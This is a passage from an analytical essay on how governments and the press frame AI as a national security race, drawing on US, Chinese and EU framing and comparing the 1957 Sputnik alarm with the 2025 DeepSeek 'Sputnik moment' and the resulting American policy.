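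National framing also appears in discussions of regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds a theme it calls "AI nationalism" in the US Senate's Oversight of AI hearings of 2023 and 2024. Speakers tied AI to American business, innovation and democracy, which made criticism of the technology sound like criticism of the country.

The LessWrong post *What Washington Says About AGI* identifies roughly 20 members of Congress who take artificial general intelligence seriously. Some, including Senators Bernie Sanders and Richard Blumenthal, also worry about safety, whereas Representatives Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie discuss only the danger of losing to China. The author used one language model to collect members' public statements and another to score them, and warns that the results are noisy.

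Some members of Congress worry about AI both as a threat to their own country and as a threat to everyone. In June 2025, a House committee that examines China held a hearing on competition between China and the United States. The defence analyst Thomas Mahnken described a "long-term techno-security competition" between the two countries, as The Independent reported. At the same hearing, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems, then whether the United States might, and whether the world might have to contain the result. Such a loss of control would threaten China as well as the United States.

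By 2026 the two positions had become quite distinct. Senator Jim Banks called AI "a moral race" as well as an economic and a security one (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Common Dreams quotes him as saying that the people building AI admit it "could threaten the future of humanity". Companies have used both kinds of language. The head of Google's AI laboratory had signed the extinction statement, and in 2025 Google wrote to the government of a "global AI competition" (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025).

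### What the press writes about

Officials and the public also learn about AI from the news. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than seven million articles published by American news sources between 2012 and 2020. They looked for four ways of describing AI in the 125,567 articles that mentioned it.

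| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

The competition frame appeared in a much larger share of AI articles than the killer robots frame, which came closest to presenting AI as a threat to humanity. The two shares had been almost equal in 2015, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was actively seeking publicity. Imbrie and colleagues worry that agreement in the press on a story of competition could make it harder for countries to cooperate on testing and safety.

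I would be cautious about reading the table as a measure of securitization. The competition frame includes rivalry between companies, and Google is the organisation that these articles mention most often. About 30% of the frame's occurrences come from PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which mainly distribute press releases. The *New York Times* used the killer robots frame more often than the competition frame, by 121 to 105. The killer robots frame is also imprecise, because its search terms included both "existential risk" and "laws of war", and a weapon can break the laws of war without endangering humanity. More than 95% of articles about AI used none of the four frames.

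Some people who mention a race don't want one. CSET's *Mainframes*, an earlier study of about 4,000 articles, separated people who used the competition frame to motivate an audience from people who used it to criticise. In the United States, those who used it to motivate came mostly from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

The CSET counts stop two years before ChatGPT. A more recent report by the media-measurement firm CARMA, *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), examined 6,006 articles from 45 markets published between January and June 2026. "AI arms race" was the fourth most common story, after AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails and AI as a trusted partner. CARMA also tracked the story of AI as an existential threat, but it did not reach the top four. Between 2025 and 2026, press attention to risks shifted from the loss of human oversight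 to more immediate dangers such as cybercrime, surveillance and autonomous weapons. On these figures, the press was talking more about AI as a strategic asset in the months when warnings about dangerous AI were becoming more serious, as a later section describes.

### China

Researchers studying China have to work out who the audience is in a one-party state. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that it extends beyond the ruling elite. In his account, the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Beijing needs their help because local officials and private firms carry out much of its AI policy.

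According to Zeng, this language works in China because of old anxieties about falling behind in technology and the government's concern for regime security. The regime is a different referent object from the country or humanity. A chatbot that undermined the Communist Party's account of history would threaten the Party's rule without threatening China's survival. Zeng also thinks the strategy could backfire, because a nationalist and inward-looking policy may damage China's AI industry.

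Zeng applied the idea to the alarm over ChatGPT in *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025). ChatGPT's success made Chinese officials fear that they were losing ground to the United States and that the technology would threaten the Party's ideology. They responded by regulating generative AI while promoting China's own systems. DeepSeek's success then alarmed the United States, and Zeng writes that the race intensified. In his account each country's progress frightens the other, as the security dilemma predicts. But China's first response included controls as well as acceleration. ChatGPT's popularity also gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to copy it, so it is hard to know how fast they would have moved without any official alarm.

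At the United Nations, Chinese diplomats link AI mostly to development and governance. In *Framing AI at the UN*, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) coded 794 speeches from 2024 and 2025 and counted the themes that occurred together with AI. Development made up 40% of these pairings, governance 29.4% and security 13.1%. Criticism of the West or of hegemony made up only 1.7%, or seven passages, and including references to the United States added one more passage.

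This is partly because the diplomats are addressing developing countries and want them to see China as a partner. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło point out that the speeches avoid awkward subjects such as surveillance. Chinese leaders are blunter at home. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China had to "face up to the gap" in AI and "firmly seize the initiative". In April 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in the Party's leading theory journal that military AI was becoming a key front in the rivalry between great powers (MLex, *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry*, 2026).

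Chhabra (2025) later quoted Xi's remarks to the Politburo in testimony to a Senate committee, as evidence that China was mobilizing vast resources to catch up with and overtake the United States. A speech meant to rouse Chinese officials thus became a sign to American officials that the two countries were in a race.

Chinese leaders also warn of shared danger, to domestic as well as foreign audiences. Speaking to the country's scientists in July 2026, Xi called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", which Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes as an escalation in his rhetoric. At the 2026 World AI Forum, he asked for measures to "forestall loss of control". That quotation comes from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence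 and has an interest in showing that China would cooperate. Chhabra and MIRI both appear to quote Xi accurately, but someone who read only one of them would get a very lopsided idea of Chinese policy.

In February 2025 China launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats as an important sign of where the Chinese debate is heading. Chinese writers do not necessarily see a conflict between national and global security. China Daily cites a commentary on the country's revised AI safety framework by Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who says in a single sentence that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Wang does not say which should come first if they conflict, a choice that a government under pressure would have to make.

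### Europe, and what "safety" means

The role of security in the European Union's AI policy was disputed from the start, although the EU is known for regulating AI as a product. *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023) describes arguments over whether AI's military uses should shape the regulation of AI in general, and whether an alliance with the United States should take priority over Europe's own rules. It uses "securitization" loosely, to mean giving security priority over aims such as individual rights or economic gain. It also argues that governments that see a technology as a security matter may become more eager for international agreements, because they fear an arms race without them. This counts against the idea that security talk always leads to a race. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security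 purposes, which kept the dispute over security largely out of the law.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025 by measuring which words tend to appear near "safety". The closest word was "health" in the European texts, as one would expect in product law. It was "robustness", an engineering term, in the American texts and "stability" in the Chinese ones. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name, and that this undermines the idea that they are competing over a single asset.

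The European result looks solid because "health" occurs dozens of times, but the American result does not look solid. Guo and Zhang moved a fifteen-word window through each text, and "robustness" appears in only fifteen windows, as many as a single use would produce. The same is true of "reliability", the next closest term. Their conclusion about competition also goes too far, since two governments can regulate chatbots for different reasons and still compete for the same chips and engineers.

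The Chinese result raises a more practical problem, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In these texts it covers everything from model testing to social order and state security. When a foreign scientist warns that a system is unsafe, a Chinese official may therefore read a sentence that could equally be about national security. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) is more hopeful. It codes 44 American and Chinese documents to find risks that both sides describe in similar ways. But it discusses only topics on which the two sides overlap at least moderately, so it is a better guide to what the two governments could talk about than to how far apart they are.

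## What did the alarm over Sputnik change?

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, a 184-pound metal sphere, into orbit. President Eisenhower never accepted that there was an emergency, and the people who declared one got less than they asked for. People who want a national effort on some technology still hope for a "Sputnik moment", an event they can present as proof that a rival has pulled ahead and that the effort is necessary. They usually picture a shocked country that united behind its government and went on to reach the moon. Many used the phrase about DeepSeek in 2025.

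### Eisenhower against the Senate

The launch did not surprise the American government. Both countries had promised satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a shared research programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. The National Security Council (1957), which advises the president, heard on 10 October that American intelligence had expected the Soviet Union to be able to launch a satellite from November. The United States had assigned its own satellite to the Navy, using a new rocket called Vanguard, to avoid disrupting work on military missiles. *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter in the book *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), recounts that Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told President Eisenhower that an Army rocket could have launched a satellite a year or more earlier.

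Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October 1957 that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota", though he granted that the Soviets must have a very powerful rocket (*The President's News Conference*, 1957). The next day, he told the National Security Council that officials should stand by the existing satellite plan. Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, agreed because he feared that American science would be drawn into a race to do everything before the Russians did. When another official suggested trying to reach the moon first, Eisenhower replied that the country couldn't possibly try to outdo the Soviets in every field.

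Eisenhower was a little less calm in private. According to NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone*, he had asked the secretary of defense on 8 October, the day before the press conference, to have the Army prepare a rocket for a satellite launch. The order reached the Army a month later.

Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic Senate majority leader, took the opposite position. His hearings on missiles and satellites opened on 25 November and, according to NASA's *60 years ago*, included 73 expert witnesses and more than 1,300 pages of testimony. In January he told fellow Democrats that whoever won the race for space would have "total control over the earth", and he complained that the administration was making its decisions "within the framework of the government's annual budget". This was a securitizing move, because Johnson named a rival, claimed that the country's survival was at stake and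 objected to ordinary budget rules. He was also a leading candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination in 1960.

A committee under H. Rowan Gaither made the most alarming case. Eisenhower had appointed it in April 1957, before Sputnik, to study a $40 billion plan for shelters against nuclear attack. Its report, delivered on 7 November, went far beyond shelters. The committee recommended increasing the planned number of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600 and of intermediate-range missiles from 60 to 240. The most urgent measures would cost an extra $3–5 billion a year for five years. Without them, the committee warned, Soviet missiles might be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground by 1959. The historian David Snead points out that the committee never assessed how likely the Soviet Union was to attack. Somebody leaked the findings, and in December the *Washington Post*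 reported that they showed the country in the gravest danger in its history.

Eisenhower treated all this as normal politics. He thought that defence had to compete with other goods, above all a sound economy, and that a "garrison state" would destroy what it was supposed to protect. His best evidence against the alarm came from American U-2 spy planes, which had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found no sign that it was deploying intercontinental missiles. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, advised him to tell the public about the flights, but Eisenhower refused because he did not want to endanger them. Secrecy is usually a consequence of securitization, but here it hindered a president who was trying to calm the public.

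But the photographs might not have settled the argument. They covered only strips of the Soviet Union, and the CIA's analysts, who had access to them, soon predicted hundreds of Soviet missiles.

### How frightened was the public?

Most Americans were less alarmed than newspaper coverage suggested. In *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958), the social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed the polls a year after the launch. In one of them, 13% of respondents thought that the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36% that it was behind but would catch up, and 46% that it was at least level. American Heritage presents a Gallup poll in which half of Americans believed the Soviets were ahead as a sign of panic. That figure nearly matches the 49% in the first poll who thought the country was behind, but most of them expected it to catch up.

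Eisenhower's approval rating fell from 79% in January 1957 to 57% in November. During those months, the economy was also weak, and he sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce the desegregation of a school. The pollster Claude Robinson concluded that Eisenhower's popularity had dropped over the summer and that Sputnik did not reduce it further. In Robinson's survey, 40% of people had dismissed the satellite without serious thought.

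Some of this calm came from ignorance. Only about 17% of people in a Baltimore survey had a realistic idea of what an earth satellite was, and the many articles published after the launch barely changed that. Still, the polls make it hard to argue that a terrified public forced the government to act. Michael thought any trauma occurred in Washington, where officials judged the public's mood from the press. Congress was the audience that mattered, because it could approve the money, and many of its members acted as though their voters were frightened.

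### What the government did, and what it had already planned

Five measures usually appear in accounts of the American response. All of them had roots in plans or institutions older than Sputnik.

| Measure | Date and scale | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | Commitments rose from $1.365 billion in the 1957 fiscal year to $2.077 billion in 1958 | Five missiles already in development; spending up from $3 million in 1953 |
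| Defence budget | About $2 billion more | Eisenhower had requested $38.4 billion in January 1957, and Congress had approved $35.3 billion |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | February 1958 | The armed services already ran space projects, including a reconnaissance satellite |
| NASA, the civilian space agency | Signed into law in July 1958, opened on 1 October | An aeronautics agency founded in 1915, which became its core |
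| National Defense Education Act | September 1958; the administration had proposed $1.6 billion over four years | Repeated attempts to pass federal aid for schools |

The Department of Defense's *Semiannual Report of the Secretary of Defense* (1959) shows missile spending rising 52% in a year, but that fiscal year began in July 1957, three months before Sputnik, and spending was already climbing steeply. Better evidence of acceleration is that in November 1957 the department ordered two intermediate-range missiles, Thor and Jupiter, into production before it had finished evaluating them. In February 1958 it approved a new intercontinental missile, Minuteman, which was easier to protect and quicker to fire. But it also went ahead with a pre-Sputnik plan to cut personnel costs, and the armed forces shrank by 195,000 people that year.

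The extra $2 billion for defence was well below what the Gaither committee wanted. It roughly matched what Congress had cut from Eisenhower's request in the summer, which Time's *Defense* pointed out when the same politicians accused him of neglecting the armed forces. But the alarm did make extra spending harder for a president to refuse. Time declared Eisenhower's $38 billion ceiling on defence spending "as dead as a rubber check", and he accepted the additional money even though he thought it unnecessary.

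The education act depended most on the language of security. The Senate had passed bills for federal aid to education in the previous three Congresses, but all of them had died in the House, according to a Senate history quoted by STS Infrastructures. Marion Folsom, the cabinet member responsible for education, later recalled that he and Eisenhower had decided before the launch to concentrate on science and mathematics. After the launch, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, Senate clerk Stewart McClure suggested presenting an education bill as a defence measure, and its sponsors put "National Defense" in the title. One of them, Representative Carl Elliott, was holding hearings on education when he heard about Sputnik. In WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*, an aide recalled that Elliott called and said, "This is our chance to do something."

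Sputnik gave supporters of an old policy a better argument, but it did not securitize education by the stricter standard adopted at the start, which requires exceptional measures. Elliott's bill went through ordinary committees and votes, and it paid for student loans and language teaching.

Security institutions did not take over space either. ARPA, part of the Defense Department, briefly ran all military space projects. Eisenhower wanted to keep non-military projects in the department too, saying that he didn't think "we have an enemy on the moon". James Killian, whom he had appointed as his science adviser in November 1957, persuaded him that a civilian agency should run everything without a military purpose. Congress agreed, and the space programme that followed the scare was more civilian than Eisenhower had first intended.

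NASA also made a much larger race possible. In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit, President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a moon landing, and NASA was ready to attempt it. Nobody in the government had planned anything like it in 1957. The alarm over Sputnik therefore sped up space development beyond earlier plans, though the largest increase came after a second Soviet success and under a president who welcomed the contest.

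### The missile gap

The alarm also affected what American officials believed about Soviet weapons. In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational intercontinental missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 they predicted 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961 they reported 10 to 25, a figure they later lowered. These figures come from the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), which contains a review by CIA official Howard Stoertz.

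Stoertz argued that the estimates had contributed to the missile gap scare but had not caused it. He listed Sputnik, Nikita Khrushchev's boasts and the Soviet Union's earlier success with shorter-range missiles among the things that misled analysts. The analysts could observe test flights but knew almost nothing about production. When they found no launch sites, they reasoned that the sites might be somewhere they could not see. The Soviet leadership had probably decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of its first missiles, which were cumbersome, and to wait for a better design.

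In a February 1961 briefing note, Sherman Kent, the CIA's chief estimator, called the evidence on deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and wrote that the agencies could have waited for more if the weapon had been less important. Because it seemed to be the greatest danger to the country, they felt obliged to give numbers. Politicians then compared those numbers with American plans. Accepting an issue as a matter of survival can create a demand for precise forecasts that nobody can make.

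Not everyone in the government believed in the missile gap. Wilkinson, in *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space*, quotes a report that Killian sent to Eisenhower in December 1957. It called American progress on missiles "impressive" and explained that the United States was behind because it had started later. But according to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations had to make policy while most officials expected a growing Soviet lead.

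The United States based Thor missiles in Britain and Jupiters in Italy and Turkey, partly to cover the years before its intercontinental missiles were ready. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and sped up the Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris in his first months in office. When estimates of the Soviet missile force fell sharply in September 1961, he did not cancel the increase. By then the programmes had contractors and supporters in Congress, and the Air Force wanted several times as many missiles as it eventually got.

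The American alarm over Sputnik, rather than any American programme, encouraged the Soviet Union to go faster. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* notes that Soviet leaders were unenthusiastic about the launch at first. Then they saw the reaction abroad, and the American outcry showed Khrushchev how much prestige there was to win. He asked his engineers for another satellite in time for the anniversary of the Russian Revolution, and they launched Sputnik 2, with a dog on board, on 3 November.

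For about four years, Khrushchev let Americans believe he had a missile force that he did not have, which was far cheaper than building one. In January 1958 his government even announced that it would cut its armed forces by 300,000 men, a move analysed by American diplomats in documents published in the U.S. State Department's *FRUS, 1958-60*. His bluff ended in October 1961, when the Pentagon announced that the United States was well ahead. The next year he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. Historians disagree about how much he wanted to correct the imbalance and how much he wanted to protect Fidel Castro, but most give the imbalance some weight. After he had to withdraw the missiles, the Soviet Union quickly built intercontinental ones and overtook the American number around the end of the decade.

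The alarm over Sputnik seems to have enlarged a race that was already under way. The Soviets had been working on long-range rockets since 1945, and the United States had given its own missiles top priority well before Sputnik. After the alarm, the United States accelerated and the Soviet Union eventually accelerated in reply. This fits the claim that emergency declarations speed up competition between states, though less well than it first appears, because the Soviet build-up came several years after the speeches of 1957 and followed American deployments and a humiliation in Cuba.

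### Talks after Sputnik

The same years produced some of the first agreements of the Cold War. The main disarmament talks before Sputnik, held in London, were already failing. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) shows Eisenhower and his secretary of state working out on 28 August how to answer a speech by the Soviet delegate and the news that the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile. The talks broke up in September, before Sputnik was launched, so the alarm over it cannot have caused their failure.

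The alarm may have lost the United States a small chance to cooperate with the Soviet Union in space. The Soviets offered to carry American instruments on one of their satellites, and Quarles told the Security Council that the government was inclined to "find a good reason to refuse". He argued that American instruments were better, so the Soviets would learn more from the exchange. He was reasoning as a competitor, although the president had told reporters a day earlier that the American satellite programme had never been considered a race.

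The halt in nuclear testing was the most important result of 1958. The Soviet Union announced a suspension in March, after completing a series of its own tests. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and agreed on how a network of monitoring posts could detect explosions. Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if negotiations began. The Soviets tested a few more times in early November. After that, all three nuclear powers, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain, stopped testing until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

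Public pressure for the halt came mostly from fear of radioactive fallout, which had grown since an American test in 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. Fallout, unlike Sputnik, was a danger signal, because it harmed people no matter who set off the bomb. But Sputnik helped indirectly by changing who advised Eisenhower. Before it, the scientists with the most influence on him, such as Edward Teller, opposed a test ban. The alarm brought Killian and his committee into the White House, and in the spring of 1958 they advised that the United States could monitor a ban and would benefit from one.

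A conference on preventing surprise attack, which opened in Geneva in November 1958, owed more to the fear of missiles but achieved much less. Western delegates wanted to discuss how inspectors could watch missiles and bombers, while the Soviets wanted to discuss troop cuts and nuclear weapons in Germany. The conference adjourned after about six weeks without agreement. Inspections might have calmed the Americans by revealing how few missiles the Soviet Union had, but Khrushchev probably could not risk revealing that.

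The United States and the Soviet Union agreed more easily where they had little to give up. Neither had weapons in Antarctica, and in December 1959 they and ten other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and lets each party inspect the others' stations. The treaty grew out of the International Geophysical Year, the programme that had also produced Sputnik.

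Agreement on space took longer. Johnson urged countries to keep space free of conflict in a speech to a United Nations committee on 17 November 1958, according to the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). Ten months earlier, he had told his party that whoever won space would control the earth. One legal question was almost settled by then. The Eisenhower administration had hoped to establish that satellites could pass over any country, and no government protested when Sputnik did so. The Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the moon, followed in 1967. By that time the Cuban crisis had frightened both governments, and neither had found much military use for bombs in orbit.

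The missile gap damaged diplomacy most clearly in 1960. Under pressure to find out how many missiles the Soviet Union had, Eisenhower approved more U-2 flights, and on 1 May the Soviets shot one down as it searched for launch sites. Two weeks later Khrushchev walked out of a summit in Paris where the leaders were due to discuss a test ban. The ban finally signed in 1963 still allowed underground tests.

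## What followed when DeepSeek was called a Sputnik moment?

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers). In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Mok judged R1 about as good as OpenAI's reasoning model o1, at a small fraction of the price. DeepSeek also published R1's weights under a licence that let anyone download and change them.

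The number that people repeated most, a training cost of $5.6 million, belonged to V3, an ordinary language model that DeepSeek had released in December. Huw Roberts, in RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, compares it with an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but adds that the full cost, including hardware, labour and experiments, was much higher. (RUSI is a British defence think tank.)

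On 27 January, a week after the release, investors feared that AI might need far fewer chips than they had thought. American technology shares lost about $1 trillion, including $589 billion from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. R1 was almost purely a signal of capability. People argued much more about who had built it and how cheaply than about whether it was safe.

### Who made the comparison, and why

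Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told a journalist that DeepSeek's success was a "Sputnik moment" more than two weeks before the crash, according to *The real DeepSeek revelation* (Albergotti, 2025). R1 had not yet been released, so he must have meant an earlier model. Lehane wanted the United States to do everything it could to attract the hundreds of billions of dollars that investors around the world had set aside for AI. OpenAI stood to receive a good deal of that money. On 21 January, President Trump announced Stargate, a private venture to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, with OpenAI as a main partner.

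The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the comparison famous when he posted on 26 January that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). His firm, which invests in technology companies, had paid for a website opposing a Californian bill on AI safety testing on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" (Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). Albergotti thinks that Andreessen's post and others like it helped to panic investors. If so, the phrase helped drive money out of American AI companies, although Lehane had used it to bring money in.

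Politicians reacted to DeepSeek after the stock market did. On 27 January, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, spoke about "today's announcement from China", although DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier and the news that day was the fall in share prices. In these remarks, printed as *Artificial Intelligence* (Schumer, 2025), he said only that others were calling it a Sputnik moment. He went further in a second speech, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*. He said that if America fell behind China on AI, it would fall behind "everywhere", including militarily, and that America must not let China win the contest for artificial general intelligence.

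Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries" on the same Monday, but he also welcomed cheaper models because "you don't have to spend as much money", according to Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that R1 proved Trump was right to scrap President Biden's executive order on AI, because China had not put similar limits on its own companies. But Meyer points out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules.

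Lehane returned to the subject in a Fox Business opinion article, *DeepSeek is the newest front in the AI competition*. He wrote that investors had drawn the wrong conclusion, because more efficient AI makes data centres more valuable, much as cheaper cars made highways more valuable. Unless America built faster, he argued, it would be "effectively handing the future to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party).

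Schumer's second speech comes closest of these statements to a securitizing move. He named a rival and said that the country's position in every field was at stake. But he asked for legislation and investment that both parties could support, which is ordinary politics, whereas Lyndon Johnson in 1958 had complained about having to work within the annual budget. Each speaker also took DeepSeek as a reason for the policy he already favoured. Lehane wanted data centres, David Sacks wanted less regulation, and Schumer wanted to continue the work on AI he had begun in the previous Congress. They may all have been sincere, but there is little sign that R1 changed any of their minds.

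### Reasons to reject the comparison

Roberts would use the term "Sputnik moment" only if China actually surpassed the United States, and he saw little sign of that. DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia H800 chips obtained before American export controls covered them in October 2023, so the controls had not yet taken full effect. DeepSeek's founder said access to chips was the company's biggest problem. Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques, and since the models were open, they could copy the rest and run them on more hardware.

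Roberts thinks a true Sputnik moment could happen in two ways. American companies might slowly realise that China had gained more by using cheap AI across its economy than they had by building ever larger models. Or Chinese scientists might succeed with a different approach, such as AI modelled on the brain, while American companies were still relying entirely on larger models.

In *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Yasir Atalan rejected the Sputnik comparison. The Soviet Union built Sputnik largely without American help, while DeepSeek relied on American chips and on research that both countries share. AI also advances in many small steps, so a single release cannot settle who is ahead. Even so, Atalan warned that the next Chinese breakthrough might be a Sputnik moment unless the United States invested more in AI infrastructure,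 encouraged open models and reformed its export controls. He therefore recommended much of what the people declaring an emergency wanted.

Other writers disagreed about the value of the analogy. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, thought it revealed more about American anxieties than about DeepSeek, while Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, called the episode in some ways a bigger deal than the original. Roberts and Atalan make the stronger case about who was ahead in January 2025, but a mistaken alarm can still affect what states do. After 1957, the United States built missiles amid fears of a missile gap that did not exist.

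### What changed in Washington

On 27 January, the market fell and politicians began to talk about DeepSeek. Putting the main American measures before and after that date in order helps show whether the alarm sped anything up.

| Measure | Timing | Link to DeepSeek | Would it have come anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's 2023 executive order | 20 January 2025, before the alarm | David Sacks cited R1 afterwards to defend it | Yes |
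| Stargate | 21 January, before the alarm | Lehane cited R1 afterwards as a reason to build faster | Yes |
| Limits on chip sales to China | Mostly before: October 2022, October 2023 and January 2025 | Members of Congress cited R1 as evidence of leaks | Mostly yes |
| Bans on government devices | From late January, after the alarm | Aimed at DeepSeek by name | Probably not |
| House Select Committee report | April 2025, after the alarm | DeepSeek was its subject | No |
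| AI Action Plan | Ordered on 23 January, published on 23 July | The opening mentions the space race, not DeepSeek | Yes, perhaps in milder words |

The measures that did most to speed up development came before DeepSeek was called a Sputnik moment. Trump repealed Biden's order on the day R1 came out, as he had promised during his campaign. Stargate's backers must have spent months arranging it, and Lehane wrote that work was already under way in Texas. On 30 January OpenAI announced that it would supply models to the US national laboratories for uses including nuclear security (WGBH, 2025). The deal brought AI closer to security institutions, but the two sides could hardly have negotiated it in the three days since the crash. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* traces several of the central measures back to the Biden administration.

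The measures that clearly followed from the alarm were narrower. Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices on 31 January, and members of Congress soon proposed a similar ban for federal devices. Governments had already banned TikTok from their devices, so they might have banned DeepSeek without any talk of Sputnik. In April the House Select Committee on China published a report on DeepSeek. The committee argued that DeepSeek's chatbot suppresses or alters politically sensitive answers in line with Chinese censorship, according to *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025). These measures may worsen relations, but they do not make any country's AI more powerful.

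Chip policy is harder to judge, because the US both tightened and loosened export controls after the alarm. In April 2025, Trump's administration required licences for sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In May it withdrew Biden's "diffusion rule", introduced just before he left office in January, which capped how many advanced chips most countries could buy. In July it agreed to let H20 sales resume, and Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200 as well.

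Supporters and opponents of these chip sales both appealed to the AI race. David Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" when he defended selling advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*). He thinks America wins if the rest of the world runs on American technology. Schumer attacked the H200 decision because he said it would help China win (*Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision*). Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If the same language can justify both selling chips and withholding them, it doesn't help much in predicting which policy a government will choose.

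The table probably understates the effect of the alarm, because it lists what the government did and not what it decided against. DeepSeek gave opponents of AI regulation a new argument. OpenAI's submission to the government on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, according to Transformer, and cited the need to beat China as a reason for faster construction of data centres, wider government use of AI and looser copyright rules on training data. No one can know how many safety rules Congress would have passed in 2025 if R1 had been a mediocre model, but it may well have passed none, given that Trump was president.

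### The Action Plan as a race document

The White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is the clearest official statement that the United States is in a race. It begins by saying that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Asia Times quotes the next lines, which promise economic and military benefits to whoever has the largest AI ecosystem and refer to America's victory in the space race. A statement by Trump at the front of the plan calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

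Little of this can have come from DeepSeek, because the administration had decided to compete before the alarm began. Trump signed the order that required the plan on 23 January and gave officials 180 days to write it, according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*. The order already referred to the need to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", four days before the market fell. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, head of the AI company Scale AI, had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI War".

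The plan is also a strange case for securitization theory because it used the language of national security mostly to free private companies from rules, rather than to give the government extraordinary powers. Congress kept the authority it had. The plan contains more than 90 policy actions, and Transformer summarises the main ones as removing regulatory barriers, speeding up AI infrastructure projects, discouraging state laws on AI and getting the government, especially the Department of Defense, to buy more AI. It also includes some safety measures, such as research on how to interpret and control AI systems and government tests of the most powerful models for national security risks. A government can therefore try hard to speed up AI without secrecy or a crash programme, and researchers who look only for exceptional measures would miss much of what matters for competition.

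### One chip, four readings

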